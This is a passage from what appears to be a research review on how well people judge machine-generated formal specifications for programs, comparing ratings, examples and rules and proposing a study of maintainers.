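A more recent study asked people to rate specifications instead of testing whether they could find faults. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits a large C program into parts, writes a contract for each, and strengthens contracts that fail to reject mutated versions of the code. For the study, 17 graduate students trained in the contract language ACSL reviewed 14 functions from open-source projects. Each function came with five specifications, one from each of four tools and one from human experts, and the students didn't know which was which. They rated each specification from 1 to 5 on two questions.

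| Source of the specification | Helps the reader understand the program | Captures what the program is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 |
| Human experts | 3.99 | 3.95 |

The differences among the bottom three rows are not statistically significant. The students could clearly tell poor specifications from good ones, but the ratings may not reflect smaller differences. In automatic tests on whole files, SpecSyn with GPT-5 scored 97% for correctness and 76% for strength, compared with 83% and 60% for SpecGen with the same model. The students rated the two tools about equally, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used only functions that all the tools could handle, where SpecSyn's advantage may have been smaller.

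The students rated each specification next to the code and didn't have to find any errors, so a contract that repeated a bug in the code could have seemed both clear and accurate. Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the English version but were no more accurate with it, which is another reason to treat ratings of clarity with caution.

### Examples and rules

A concrete example is easier to judge than a rule because the user only has to know the right answer for one input. To approve a rule, the user has to think about everything it permits, including results nobody has mentioned. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. These people did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag study, but they also had relevant training and only two possible answers, so the comparison is weak evidence that examples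 are easier.

Examples cover much less than a contract, however. The two questions about shared elements cover only two pairs of lists, while the two-way contract applies to every pair. More examples cover more cases, but each one takes the user's time and gives them another chance to make a mistake.

Examples and general rules can support each other. A person can approve some examples, and a verifier can then check the general rule against them, as in Lahiri's 2024 tool. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also used tests to check contracts in a study of 110 Dafny programs. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote postconditions that wrongly allowed results below −1. The verifier accepted the code, but the tests exposed the fault.

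A tool could also start from the rule, find an unusual result it allows, and ask the user about that result. For the one-way common-elements contract, it could ask whether [] is the right answer for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4]. A reviewer who had missed the gap in the contract would probably still say no. PatchGuru's maintainers had similar help, because each bug report came with a program that exposed the bug.

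Asking reviewers to come up with their own examples may not improve their accuracy. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, in a paper also called *STL*. They had some participants construct moves that satisfied a specification before judging it, and gave some of these participants feedback on their moves. Average accuracy was 65%, and these groups did not differ significantly from participants who only judged the specification. The game had changed, so this figure can't show an improvement over the earlier 45%.

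### What remains untested

None of these studies tested rubrics or measured how well maintainers review a specification that a model has extracted from a real issue. Wang and colleagues had people classify specifications for faulty programs, but used the results to set thresholds for automatic classification rather than to measure how reliably people review.

A direct test would give maintainers real issues with extracted specifications, some with known faults. One specification might repeat the bug as a requirement, and another might leave out part of the task, like the missing summary page. Researchers could count how many faults the maintainers caught before approving the specifications, and compare their final decisions on the patches with those of maintainers who reviewed only the issue and the patch. Giving some maintainers concrete examples and others general rules for the same issues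 would help show which form works better. The test would also need to run for weeks, because a person who has approved dozens of good specifications may read the next one less carefully.
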